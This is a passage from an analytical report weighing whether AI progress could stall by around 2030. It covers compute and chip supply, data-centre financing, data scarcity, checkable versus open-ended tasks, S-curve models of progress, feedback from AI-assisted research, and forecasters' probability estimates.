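| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Significantly upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

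Lead times grow by about a year for each tenfold increase in compute, and the delays accumulate. OpenAI had roughly $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have reached $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI's adjustment for lead times moved the date to about 2035.

But lead times can be shortened. Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, instead of the usual year or two. Developers can also apply for permits before they have the money, and build at several sites at once. Epoch AI acknowledged that the effect might be half as large as its central estimate. The largest projects show little sign of the effect so far. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

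Electricity supply is hard to speed up, and a site is little use without a grid connection. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic's partners spread 1.43 gigawatts over five sites, partly to use power connections and permits that different developers already held. The largest American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Companies can ease the problem by splitting a training run among several data centres, which lets them draw on more than one local grid.

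Chips may be the tighter limit after that. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that growth in AI compute worldwide will fall from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of the limited supply of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips. There might be 700 of these machines by 2031. If half their capacity went to AI, they could produce enough chips between 2026 and 2031 for data centres drawing 390 to 430 gigawatts. The paper's forecast is about 370 gigawatts, which is still more than ten times the level at the start of 2026. Gigawatts measure electrical power, so computing power would grow by more than that if chips did more work per watt.

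The same forecast lists two further bottlenecks: high-bandwidth memory and *advanced packaging*, which joins processors and memory into one unit. Memory made up 63% of the cost of AI chip components by 2026, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Export controls affect who receives the chips but do little to increase the total number.

For now, the leading laboratories can increase their compute faster than the world's total grows by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples, they would reach about 80% within five years.

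The world total may now be growing more slowly, which would leave less time. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that new capacity had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly 6-fold in 2023. If the total also grows 2.5-fold a year and the two laboratories keep quadrupling their computing power each year, they would reach 80% of the total in about three years, at the end of 2028. From then on they could grow only about as fast as the chip industry. The date is rough, because even a modest change in either growth rate would move it by a year or more.

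### Steady growth to 2030 or a break after 2028

*AI in 2030* examines compute, investment, data, hardware and energy and finds no compelling reason for any of them to stop the trend before 2030. If it continues until then, the largest models would use 1,000 times the training compute of the leading models at the time of writing, on clusters that cost about $200 billion. The report describes a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

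Even on these figures, the trend could not continue far beyond 2030. Epoch AI expects training compute to grow four- to fivefold a year and total installed capacity only 2.3-fold. Training compute can grow faster than capacity for now because a frontier training run uses just 2.5% of the world's AI chips. After five years at those rates, the largest run would need about 40% of all chips if training compute grew fourfold a year, and more than all of them if it grew fivefold. Longer training runs would need fewer chips at once, but a developer that spends a year on each model is slower to learn from its mistakes.

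The case for an earlier break starts from the cost of the largest training systems. A system of 100,000 chips cost about $4–5 billion in 2024, and plans for 2026 implied a cost of about $22–28 billion, which is growth of roughly 2.35 times a year. If this continued, a system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The richest companies might just manage the 2028 cost, but probably not the 2030 cost unless AI has by then become a commercial success on a scale that no technology company has achieved.

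Compute grew about 3.55-fold a year while budgets were rising. Once budgets stop rising, it grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. At the higher rate, training systems become 2,000 times more powerful between 2022 and 2028, but at the lower rate the next 2,000-fold increase takes until about 2050. In Whitfill and colleagues' formula, this slowdown would lengthen a 7-month doubling time to 26 months and a 3.6-month doubling time to about 14 months. The slowdown could be gentler at first if weak demand forced chip designers to accept lower profit margins, or it could be harsher, because designers pay for research out of sales and flat sales might make chips improve more slowly.

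These two positions are closer than their dates suggest, because in both, spending on a single cluster could pass $100 billion and what happens afterwards depends on revenue. Epoch AI's more recent work leans towards the earlier date. In May 2026 it concluded that the laboratories would use up their room to grow within a few years. To keep quadrupling compute each year after that, total AI investment, already near $1 trillion a year, would have to more than double annually. Epoch AI saw no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, since companies would still have an enormous stock of chips and better ones would keep arriving. If compute is the only thing that runs short, a slowdown between 2028 and 2031 seems much more likely than a plateau.

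### Whether revenue can pay for the chips

Investors will pay for the next generation of data centres only if they expect AI to earn the money back. Spending by the largest buyers has not declined so far. Combined capital expenditure at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, mostly on data centres, exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The companies expect to spend $720–740 billion for the year. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, reported in November that its data-centre sales had doubled again. Revenue at the AI laboratories has grown even faster, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

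| Measure | Latest figure | Growth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure of four large technology companies | Over $210 billion in Q3 2026 | 84% in a year | Fitzgerald |
| NVIDIA's data-centre revenue | $107.6 billion in a quarter | 110% in a year | NVIDIA |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $105 billion a year, at the August 2026 rate | 3.5-fold since January | You and Bye |
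| Anthropic's spending on compute | Nearly $10 billion in Q3 2026 | About 4-fold a year | Epoch AI |
| New AI computing capacity worldwide | Doubles every 9 months | About 2.5-fold a year | Epoch AI |

Spending has outrun the cash coming in. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that capital expenditure at five large companies was growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow only 23%, so spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter. That seems to have happened. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) reports negative free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, of about $33.5 billion at Amazon, $9.1 billion at Alphabet and $2.1 billion at Meta for that quarter. Microsoft had a surplus of $18.6 billion, so the four together were about $26 billion short. The rating agency S&P doesn't expect the cash flow of six such companies to recover until about 2029.

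This can happen at a profitable company, because it pays for a data centre upfront and earns the money back over years. Google assumes that its servers last six years. Recovering $730 billion evenly over six years takes about $120 billion a year, before electricity, staff and interest, and each later year of spending adds to the amount to be recovered. The true figure is lower, because the buildings last longer than the servers and some of the spending is unrelated to AI, but it is still large compared with the $105 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic take in before costs.

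On the other hand, customers are buying. 王 gives yearly growth of 39% for Amazon's cloud business, 48% for Microsoft's and 103% for Google's. The case for a break after 2028 assumed that AI might remain a product worth about $100 billion a year, a figure two companies have already passed. You and Bye expect that if combined revenue exceeds $300 billion a year by August 2027, AI will eventually be a trillion-dollar industry even if abilities stop improving then. They also note tentative signs that growth slowed during 2026. Revenue can also disappoint without any loss of interest in AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time last quarter* reports that OpenAI cut prices on two models after business customers moved work to cheaper Chinese ones, and that its loss grew faster than its revenue.

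Borrowing can cover the gap for a while. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, but lenders have since provided nearly $50 billion of debt for it, according to Epoch AI. A separate company borrows to buy the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps make the chips, covers most of the lenders' losses. With this guarantee, lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the debt. They asked for 8.5% on a riskier portion without it. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. The Information, by contrast, argues that capital is now scarcer than chips, and cites an estimate that each gigawatt of computing capacity costs up to $50 billion.

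Epoch AI seems right about 2026, but the arrangement could fail when lenders need it most. Google, which guarantees some of the data-centre leases, and Broadcom earn money from the same boom as the borrowers. A fall in demand for AI would reduce the laboratories' ability to pay and the guarantors' profits at the same time.

### What a fall in confidence would do to compute

Investors have already sold shares in companies that report strong demand. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% after the results, although its search business had also disappointed. Alphabet had raised $84.8 billion from shareholders in June to help fund its data centres. Oracle is under more strain. By July its shares had fallen 36% in the year, and its capital expenditure had reached 174% of its operating cash flow, according to CTech.

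Ma (2026), in *'How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?'*, reports that Wall Street disagreed about whether borrowing costs had reached a breaking point or could rise another quarter or half a percentage point first. Politics can also unsettle investors. A photograph caption in The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) attributes a record one-day points fall in Taiwan's main share index to uncertainty about American data-centre policy after the midterm elections. The article argues that the longer the AI surge continues, the more damage its end will do.

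Chips already installed would remain after a market fall like the one in "Slow Burn". The table below shows roughly how compute would change in the first year after a cut in spending. It assumes that the world's compute had been growing 2.5-fold a year, that a dollar buys 30% more compute each year, and that nobody retires old chips. The last column applies Whitfill and colleagues' formula to a doubling time of 3.6 months.

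| Spending on new chips | Growth in the world's compute | Doubling time of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Stays flat | 78% | 6 months |
| Falls by half | 39% | 10 months |
| Falls by 90% | 8% | Nearly 4 years |

If spending halved, AI progress would slow, but it would plateau only if spending collapsed almost completely. Such a collapse could hardly happen suddenly, because many purchases are already under contract. Fitzgerald quotes Alphabet's own figure of $924 billion in future purchase commitments.

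The laboratories could suffer more than these totals suggest. A company that has lost its investors can raise cash quickly by moving chips from research to paying customers, but that leaves less compute for the experiments it needs to develop better methods. Its models would improve more slowly even while the number of chips in the world kept rising. Laboratories that kept their funding might benefit, because bankrupt competitors and half-empty data centres would leave plenty of compute to rent cheaply.

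This kind of slowdown might also end sooner than one caused by limited chip production. You and Bye expect revenue to keep growing for a while after progress stops, as more firms adopt existing models. That growth would gradually give investors a reason to return, whereas a new chip factory would take four or five years to build.

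## The argument that current training methods will reach a limit

Progress could also stop, even with plenty of chips and money, if the methods that turn compute into ability stopped working. People who expect this usually give one of three reasons. Developers may run out of useful data. Reinforcement learning may improve models mainly at tasks whose answers a computer can check. Or progress may depend on occasional breakthroughs, and the next one may not come. Any of these could be true without the others, and different evidence would refute each.

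### Running out of useful data

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and the supply of human-written text is limited. Once developers have used the best text, they can repeat it or add worse text, but a model learns less from either. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (Redwood Research, May 2025) described reports that larger pretraining runs had been disappointing, which most people blamed on a shortage of reasonably good data. It noted that the public evidence also fitted the explanation that good data was available but models gained little from more of it.

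The view that training data is running short still had expert support in November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports on the latest five-yearly assessment by the expert panel of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). The panel attributes the main advances since 2021 to ever more data and compute, but finds that new, high-quality data is running short and that compute for frontier models costs too much. It expects a change of method rather than a plateau, with smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason driving the next phase. Stanford's separate AI Index for 2026 lists "AI capability is not plateauing" among its main findings, according to notes published by jc-aiwiki.

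If useful data were running out, each new *base model* (a model fresh from pretraining) should reduce the error in predicting unseen text by less than the one before. A sustained fall in that error, with no slowdown, would refute the claim that data is running out. OpenAI published its record of this error twelve days after the AI100 report.

The measure is *log-perplexity*, another name for pretraining loss. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the model gives a probability to each correct token (a word or piece of a word) in the test text, and log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A log-perplexity of 0.91 therefore corresponds to a typical probability of e^−0.91, or 40%. The table's figure for the unreleased model comes from a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發*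 (2026), and the others come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

| OpenAI base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

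These small drops in log-perplexity compound over a long text. For a passage of 100 tokens, lowering log-perplexity from 0.91 to 0.76 makes the correct text about three million times (e^15) more probable. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the old rate, the drop from GPT-4's level to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years. Kaplan's published curve for Anthropic's models also falls over time.

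OpenAI's record has weaknesses. The test text is a small sample of the company's own code, and a developer can improve a model's predictions of code simply by training it on more code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change may have hidden some early progress and exaggerated the contrast with 2026. But GPT-4o came out in 2024, so the change cannot explain a drop two years later.

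A more serious objection is that OpenAI was catching up. The pseudonymous commentator gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary research and a stock of unused compute all at once. This fits Epoch AI's conclusion in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor because OpenAI was concentrating on the stages after pretraining. If gw is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the future than the steep line. From GPT-3.5 to the unreleased model, log-perplexity fell by about 0.06 a year, nearly three times the old rate but less than half the new one.

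Progress in abilities has not sped up sevenfold either. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale, and a second index, the MCI, show no break in trend to match the one in log-perplexity. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that predicts text better may not gain as much from reasoning at length.

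Even with these caveats, a data shortage does not explain the slow progress before 2026. Pretraining barely advanced at OpenAI because the company was not pushing it successfully, and it improved again when the company did. As Raschka notes, OpenAI has not published the compute behind each model, so outsiders cannot tell whether it learned to get more from its data or used far more compute. If it relied on more compute, a data shortage could still limit progress once compute stops growing.

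Developers can respond to a shortage of training data by filtering text more carefully, although Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suspect in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that filtering gives only a one-time boost. They can also have models produce their own data by attempting tasks in simulations and in the real world. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think this might overcome the shortage fairly smoothly, as they write in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*. But these attempts are useful for training only if there is a way to distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

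### Tasks that a computer cannot check

A program passes or fails its tests within seconds, so a developer can collect millions of graded attempts and reward the successful ones. Judging whether a research direction was a good choice might take a year and yield only one grade. Human graders can supply some of the missing grades, but they are slow and expensive. If reinforcement learning now drives most progress, abilities that nobody can grade quickly should improve slowly, and they might level off while mathematics and programming keep improving quickly. Repeated gains on open-ended work at roughly the pace seen in programming would refute this prediction.

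Progress so far mostly fits the claim. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and that models trained to reason were improving two to three times as fast as others. Those three measures lean heavily on mathematics and programming. The fourth, an index built from the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. A computer can check these answers too, so the result suggests that gains come on the kinds of tasks developers have trained for, not on every task a computer can check. However, WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI might have missed a real acceleration.

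Mathematical results from 2026 show that current training methods can do more than recombine existing human knowledge. Genewein and colleagues list several, including a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. AI systems also produced refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving a standard logic problem takes exponentially growing time, and a computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. Nobody had written these arguments down before, so the models cannot have copied them from their training text.

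But mathematics is also the field where checking works best. Software such as the proof checker Lean can verify every step of a formal proof, so models could excel at mathematics while making little progress in management or teaching. The best direct evidence on open-ended work is still METR's November test, in which models failed to design a single useful evaluation. Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who was not surprised and said that a fuller understanding would need much more work.

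Some evidence points the other way. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which compared the company's models with human researchers at making decisions in AI research. Models from 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but the comparison does measure judgment, and the models' score rose. Judging the next step in a project may be easier than designing a useful evaluation from scratch, so both results could be right.

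The gap between checkable and open-ended work therefore looks real in late 2026, and developers have no proven way to close it. The case that it is permanent is much weaker. Models are improving at some kinds of judgment, but nobody has yet published a series of open-ended tests long enough to show how fast.

### Progress in bursts

The third argument is that methods have improved quickly but are unlikely to keep doing so. On this view, each breakthrough produces a burst of progress that follows an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then leveling off. Several bursts in a row can look like steady exponential growth, but that growth ends when no new breakthrough follows.

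Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, turned this into a model in February 2026. They divide a model's ability into a base part, which comes mainly from pretraining, and a reasoning part, which comes from training a model to work through a problem before it answers. The two parts multiply:

time horizon = constant × base × (1 + weight × reasoning)

The reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. Ge and colleagues multiply the parts because reasoning adds little to a weak base model and a lot to a strong one. Each part follows its own S-curve over time. The curve is steepest at its *inflection point*, after which each month adds less than the one before.

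A small example shows why such growth is easy to misread. Suppose each new method multiplies ability by 2 after one year, by 6 after two years and by 8 after three, with no further gains after that. Method A begins in year 0, B in year 2 and C in year 4. The last column adds a fourth method that begins in year 6.

| Year | A | B | C | Total ability | Total with a fourth method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
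| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 48 | 48 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 128 | 128 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 384 | 384 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 512 | 1,024 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 512 | 3,072 |

Between years 2 and 6, the total stays within 6% of an exponential curve that grows 2.83-fold a year. Extending that curve from year 6 gives about 3,070 in year 8, which is right if a fourth method arrives but six times too high if it doesn't. Nobody could predict the slowdown from the totals alone, because ability triples in the year before it. The only sign is that no method is in its early stage, and outsiders may not be able to see that.

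Ge and colleagues also prove that when evenly spaced S-curves are multiplied together, growth weakens as each curve passes its inflection point, and the product flattens after the last one. They then fitted their model to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025. The estimated inflection points were November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. Their projection stays close to METR's exponential trend until early July 2026 and then levels off. A single S-curve fitted to overall ability had its inflection point in June 2025.

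Both versions fit the data more closely than METR's exponential did, but this is weak support for a plateau. Ge and colleagues had more parameters to adjust and tested the curves on the same data they had used to fit them. They also measured errors in the time horizon itself, so the few newest models, which have the longest horizons, dominate the comparison. METR had fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives old and new models similar weight. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and offer the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast.

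The dates of the inflection points make the model testable. An S-curve of this type levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 appeared two months after the single curve's inflection point, with a time horizon of 137 minutes, so that curve should level off at about four and a half hours or less. Even the bottom of METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was above that. In the two-part model, both curves are past their inflection points by July 2026, so neither can double again and their product can't quadruple. The old trend would have reached about 7 hours by then, so the ceiling is below 28 hours. By November the reported time horizon was a working week. METR changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough, but time horizons did not level off when the model predicted.

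The general idea is harder to refute. Ge and colleagues said that progress would level off without another breakthrough, but almost any improvement can be called a breakthrough after the fact, including OpenAI's renewed gains in pretraining. Refuting the idea fairly would require agreeing beforehand on what counts as a new method, then seeing several years of undiminished progress without one. Genewein and colleagues give some reason to expect such progress, since they attribute most past gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes and only a few to breakthroughs like the transformer.

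There is also good evidence that progress comes in bursts. The best score on the ECI rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. In late 2026, nostalgebraist, another pseudonymous writer, looked at the companies separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's rate of progress about doubled in 2024, Anthropic's about doubled in late 2025, and neither sped up a second time. According to nostalgebraist, the simplest reading is that both had one burst from large-scale reinforcement learning and that Anthropic's came later. If so, the acceleration of 2025 and 2026 is weak evidence about whether another will follow.

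### When AI research feeds on itself

According to Mowshowitz, METR's assessment attributes most of the same speed-up at Anthropic to AI systems doing AI research. A growing contribution from AI should make Anthropic's rate of progress keep rising, whereas if the speed-up was instead a single burst, progress should continue at its new, higher rate. Another year of data might show which explanation is right. For now, METR reports that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations.

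AI does a growing share of the work. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its systems, and that the company's engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. But research has sped up by much less. Anthropic's staff estimate that they are about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is too high, and METR estimates that the overall pace of progress has about doubled.

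This matters for all the arguments above because AI researchers might keep finding new methods when human researchers would have run out of ideas. Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the feedback would have to be. They define a *self-sustaining acceleration* as one in which progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. It occurs when

(return to research) × (research gained from ability) × (ability gained from better methods) > 1

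They estimate the first factor at 1, since research effort and algorithmic efficiency had both been growing about threefold a year. The third factor is about 6.5 when ability is measured by the ECI. A 1% increase in research effort therefore raises algorithmic efficiency by 1%, which adds 0.065 points to the ECI. To keep the loop going, those 0.065 points must increase research effort by at least another 1%, so a full point must increase it by at least about 15%.

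The middle factor is the least certain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. If staff are right in reporting a fourfold gain, each point was worth about 9%, because 1.09^16 is about 4. For each point to be worth 15%, the gain would have had to be more than ninefold. With a twofold gain, each point was worth only about 4%.

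Feedback below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9% a point, the first 1% of research effort leads to another 0.6%, then to 0.35%, and so on, until methods have improved by about 2.4% in total. At 4% a point, the total is about 1.4%. In either case, AI amplifies the effect of hiring researchers and buying chips but cannot replace them, and progress would slow if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. Above the threshold, the series no longer converges, and AI could overcome diminishing returns without more researchers or chips.

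These figures average over a period in which AI went from nearly useless to very useful in research, so the current value is probably higher. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) concludes that a moderate rise in the ECI recently produced a large rise in research labour, a much stronger link than Davidson had expected. The threshold could be close, but outsiders cannot tell how close without the laboratories' internal data.

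Even then, a shortage of chips for experiments could end the acceleration. Davidson argues that doubling the pace without an obvious shortage of compute rules out the strictest version of this limit, but that the shortage could easily begin to matter later. Some methods may also work only in very large training runs, in which case AI could not discover them with a fixed supply of chips.

An acceleration may also end because AI can improve only part of the process. Suppose a training run consists of two necessary steps that each use 50 units of resources, and AI can make only one of them more efficient. A tenfold improvement lowers the total from 100 to 55, and a hundredfold improvement only to 50.5. Progress is fast at first and then almost stops until someone improves the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes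 few resources, such as making an existing model run faster, and least where it takes many, such as designing a new model.

The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks could limit the feedback. If AI remained poor at deciding which problems are worth pursuing, the people who make those decisions would become the scarce input. But AI working on narrow, checkable problems might also discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would start to close the gap. Until then, a limit in current methods is more likely to show up as uneven progress than as a general plateau. Software and mathematics could keep advancing very quickly while work that takes months to judge changes much more slowly.

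## How likely forecasters think a stall is

Several groups have estimated the probability of something like a stall in AI progress, and their estimates range from 5% to 45%. Much of the spread exists because the groups asked different questions.

### Why the estimates differ

Some forecasters ask specifically about a plateau. Others ask people to choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress, which puts a plateau in the same category as steady improvement that falls short of what AI companies hoped for.

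The forecast's end date matters too. A 5% chance over three years is about 1.7% a year. At a constant rate, that becomes 16% over ten years, which may be the more relevant period for a school curriculum. But the rate probably won't stay constant. If growth in compute breaks down between 2028 and 2031, much of the risk of a stall will come after a three-year forecast made in 2026 ends.

Forecasters also differ on whether a restriction counts. Some estimates leave it out and others cover nothing else.

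The OECD and the Government Office for Science do not estimate how likely their scenarios are, because officials can test a policy against them without knowing which is most likely.

### The published numbers

The most direct estimate comes from *Preparing for the Age of AI*, a guide for European decision-makers by Germany's appliedAI Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and from *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked a similar question in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities. *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* (Oscar,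 December 2026) describes forecasts from the Swift Centre, which considered only deliberate delays. TED-AI, or top-expert-dominating AI, is AI at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Source | When and who | What the number covers | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| appliedAI Institute | August 2026, the institute's own assessment | Capabilities "improve only marginally compared to today's frontier models" over 36 months | 5% |
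| Murphy and colleagues | 2025, a panel of 339 experts | By 2030, a "plateau at close-to-current levels, with few improvements in capabilities" | 28% |
| Karger and colleagues | October 2025 to February 2026, economists, superforecasters and the public | "Slow" progress best describes AI in 2030 | 39–45%, depending on the group |
| Oscar | December 2026, Swift Centre forecasters | Deliberate pacing delays TED-AI by a year or more | 19% |

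The appliedAI Institute gives a 5% chance to a plateau in AI progress, 50% to progress at the recent pace, and 45% to faster progress. It separates these scenarios only by the speed of technical progress and treats policy as a consequence, so the 5% does not include restrictions on frontier systems. It also has no category for a slowdown, so it is unclear whether progress at half the recent rate would count as "plateau" or "continued pace".

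The institute regards the effects of a plateau as the minimum Europe must prepare for, and it recommends no measures solely for a plateau. That makes sense for a government worried about being overwhelmed by change, but it is less helpful to an organisation that has already spent money on the assumption that AI will improve.

The expert panel's 28% is closer to a forecast of slow progress than of a plateau, despite the description in the table. In the slow scenario that the experts read, AI in 2030 can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, at no more than a person's cost. GPT-5, released that summer, had a time horizon of a little over two hours on METR's tasks. Freelance jobs differ from those tasks, but on this rough comparison even the slow scenario meant almost two more doublings of the time horizon by 2030.

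The panel's question also asked what share of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of colleagues to call it slow, would still have answered 25% for slow progress. The institute later corrected the report to describe the answers as predicted shares.

The panel's later forecasts imply a slowdown, though the survey didn't ask about one directly. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026, when the time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, doubling about every seven months, but gave only a 50% chance of it reaching eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight in three or four years would mean doubling about every two and a half to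 three years.

Medians from separate questions may not describe any one person's view, but the typical expert seems to have expected the trend to hold for the rest of 2026 and then weaken sharply. Superforecasters expected the eight-hour level in 2028. If time horizons at 80% success are still five to ten times shorter than at 50%, the models that reached a working week at 50% success in November 2026 are already at four to eight hours at 80%.

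### The Chicago Fed study

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. For most results they combine the company employees and policy researchers as "AI experts". They had contacted 4,866 experts, and about 3% completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The team reweighted the economists' answers by region and experience to make them more representative, but this changed the results little.

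Each scenario describes what AI can do by the end of 2030, whether or not anyone uses it. A task counts only if AI can do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Respondents chose the scenario that best matched their expectations overall, so they could pick "slow" even if they expected some abilities to advance quickly.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Autonomous laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | Years of research take months or days |
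| Freelance software work | Half of the jobs that take a person a day | Almost all jobs that take five days | Better than any freelance engineer |
| Robots and vehicles | Robots can unload dishwashers in some homes | Robots do dishes as fast as people; robotaxis drive anywhere people can | Robots can help in any home or factory |
| **Average probability** | | | |
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
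| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |
| **Middle half of answers** | | | |
| AI experts | 17–60% | 30–60% | 5–20% |

The economists' growth forecasts varied less across scenarios than these descriptions might suggest. Without assuming any scenario, the median economist expected the American economy to grow 2.5% a year in 2025–2029 and in 2045–2049. Assuming rapid progress, the median forecast was 3.3% for the first period and 3.5% for the second. Forecasts assuming moderate progress fell in between.

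The share of American adults who were working or looking for work was 62.6% in January 2025. Economists expected it to fall to 61.5% by 2030 if AI progress is slow and to 59.3% if it is rapid. For 2050, they expected 59.2% and 55.0%, a difference of roughly 10 million people. Most of the fall under slow progress reflects an ageing population and other trends unrelated to AI.

| Economists' median forecast, 2030 / 2050 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
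|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in labour productivity | 2.0% / 2.0% | 2.5% / 3.0% | 3.2% / 4.0% |
| Unemployment rate | 5.0% / 5.0% | 5.0% / 6.0% | 6.0% / 6.0% |
| Workers' share of economic output | 55% / 52% | 54% / 50% | 52% / 45% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 8% / 25% | 13% / 45% | 24% / 62% |

Generative AI assisted about 3% of work hours in 2024, so economists expected its use to multiply even under slow progress. They often explained their modest growth forecasts by noting that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Karger and colleagues also found that economists disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about whether it would arrive. Knowing that progress would be slow would therefore resolve only part of a planner's uncertainty.

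These percentages have become harder to use as estimates of a stall, because the scenarios describe a level of ability in 2030, not a rate of progress. AI has already passed the slow scenario's level in software, at least by METR's measure. If all progress stopped in 2027, respondents might reasonably call the result moderate even though progress had stalled. The 39–45% therefore includes some futures without a stall and omits some with one. The survey also closed in February 2026, before evidence of faster progress appeared later that year.

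### Forecasters who expect progress to continue

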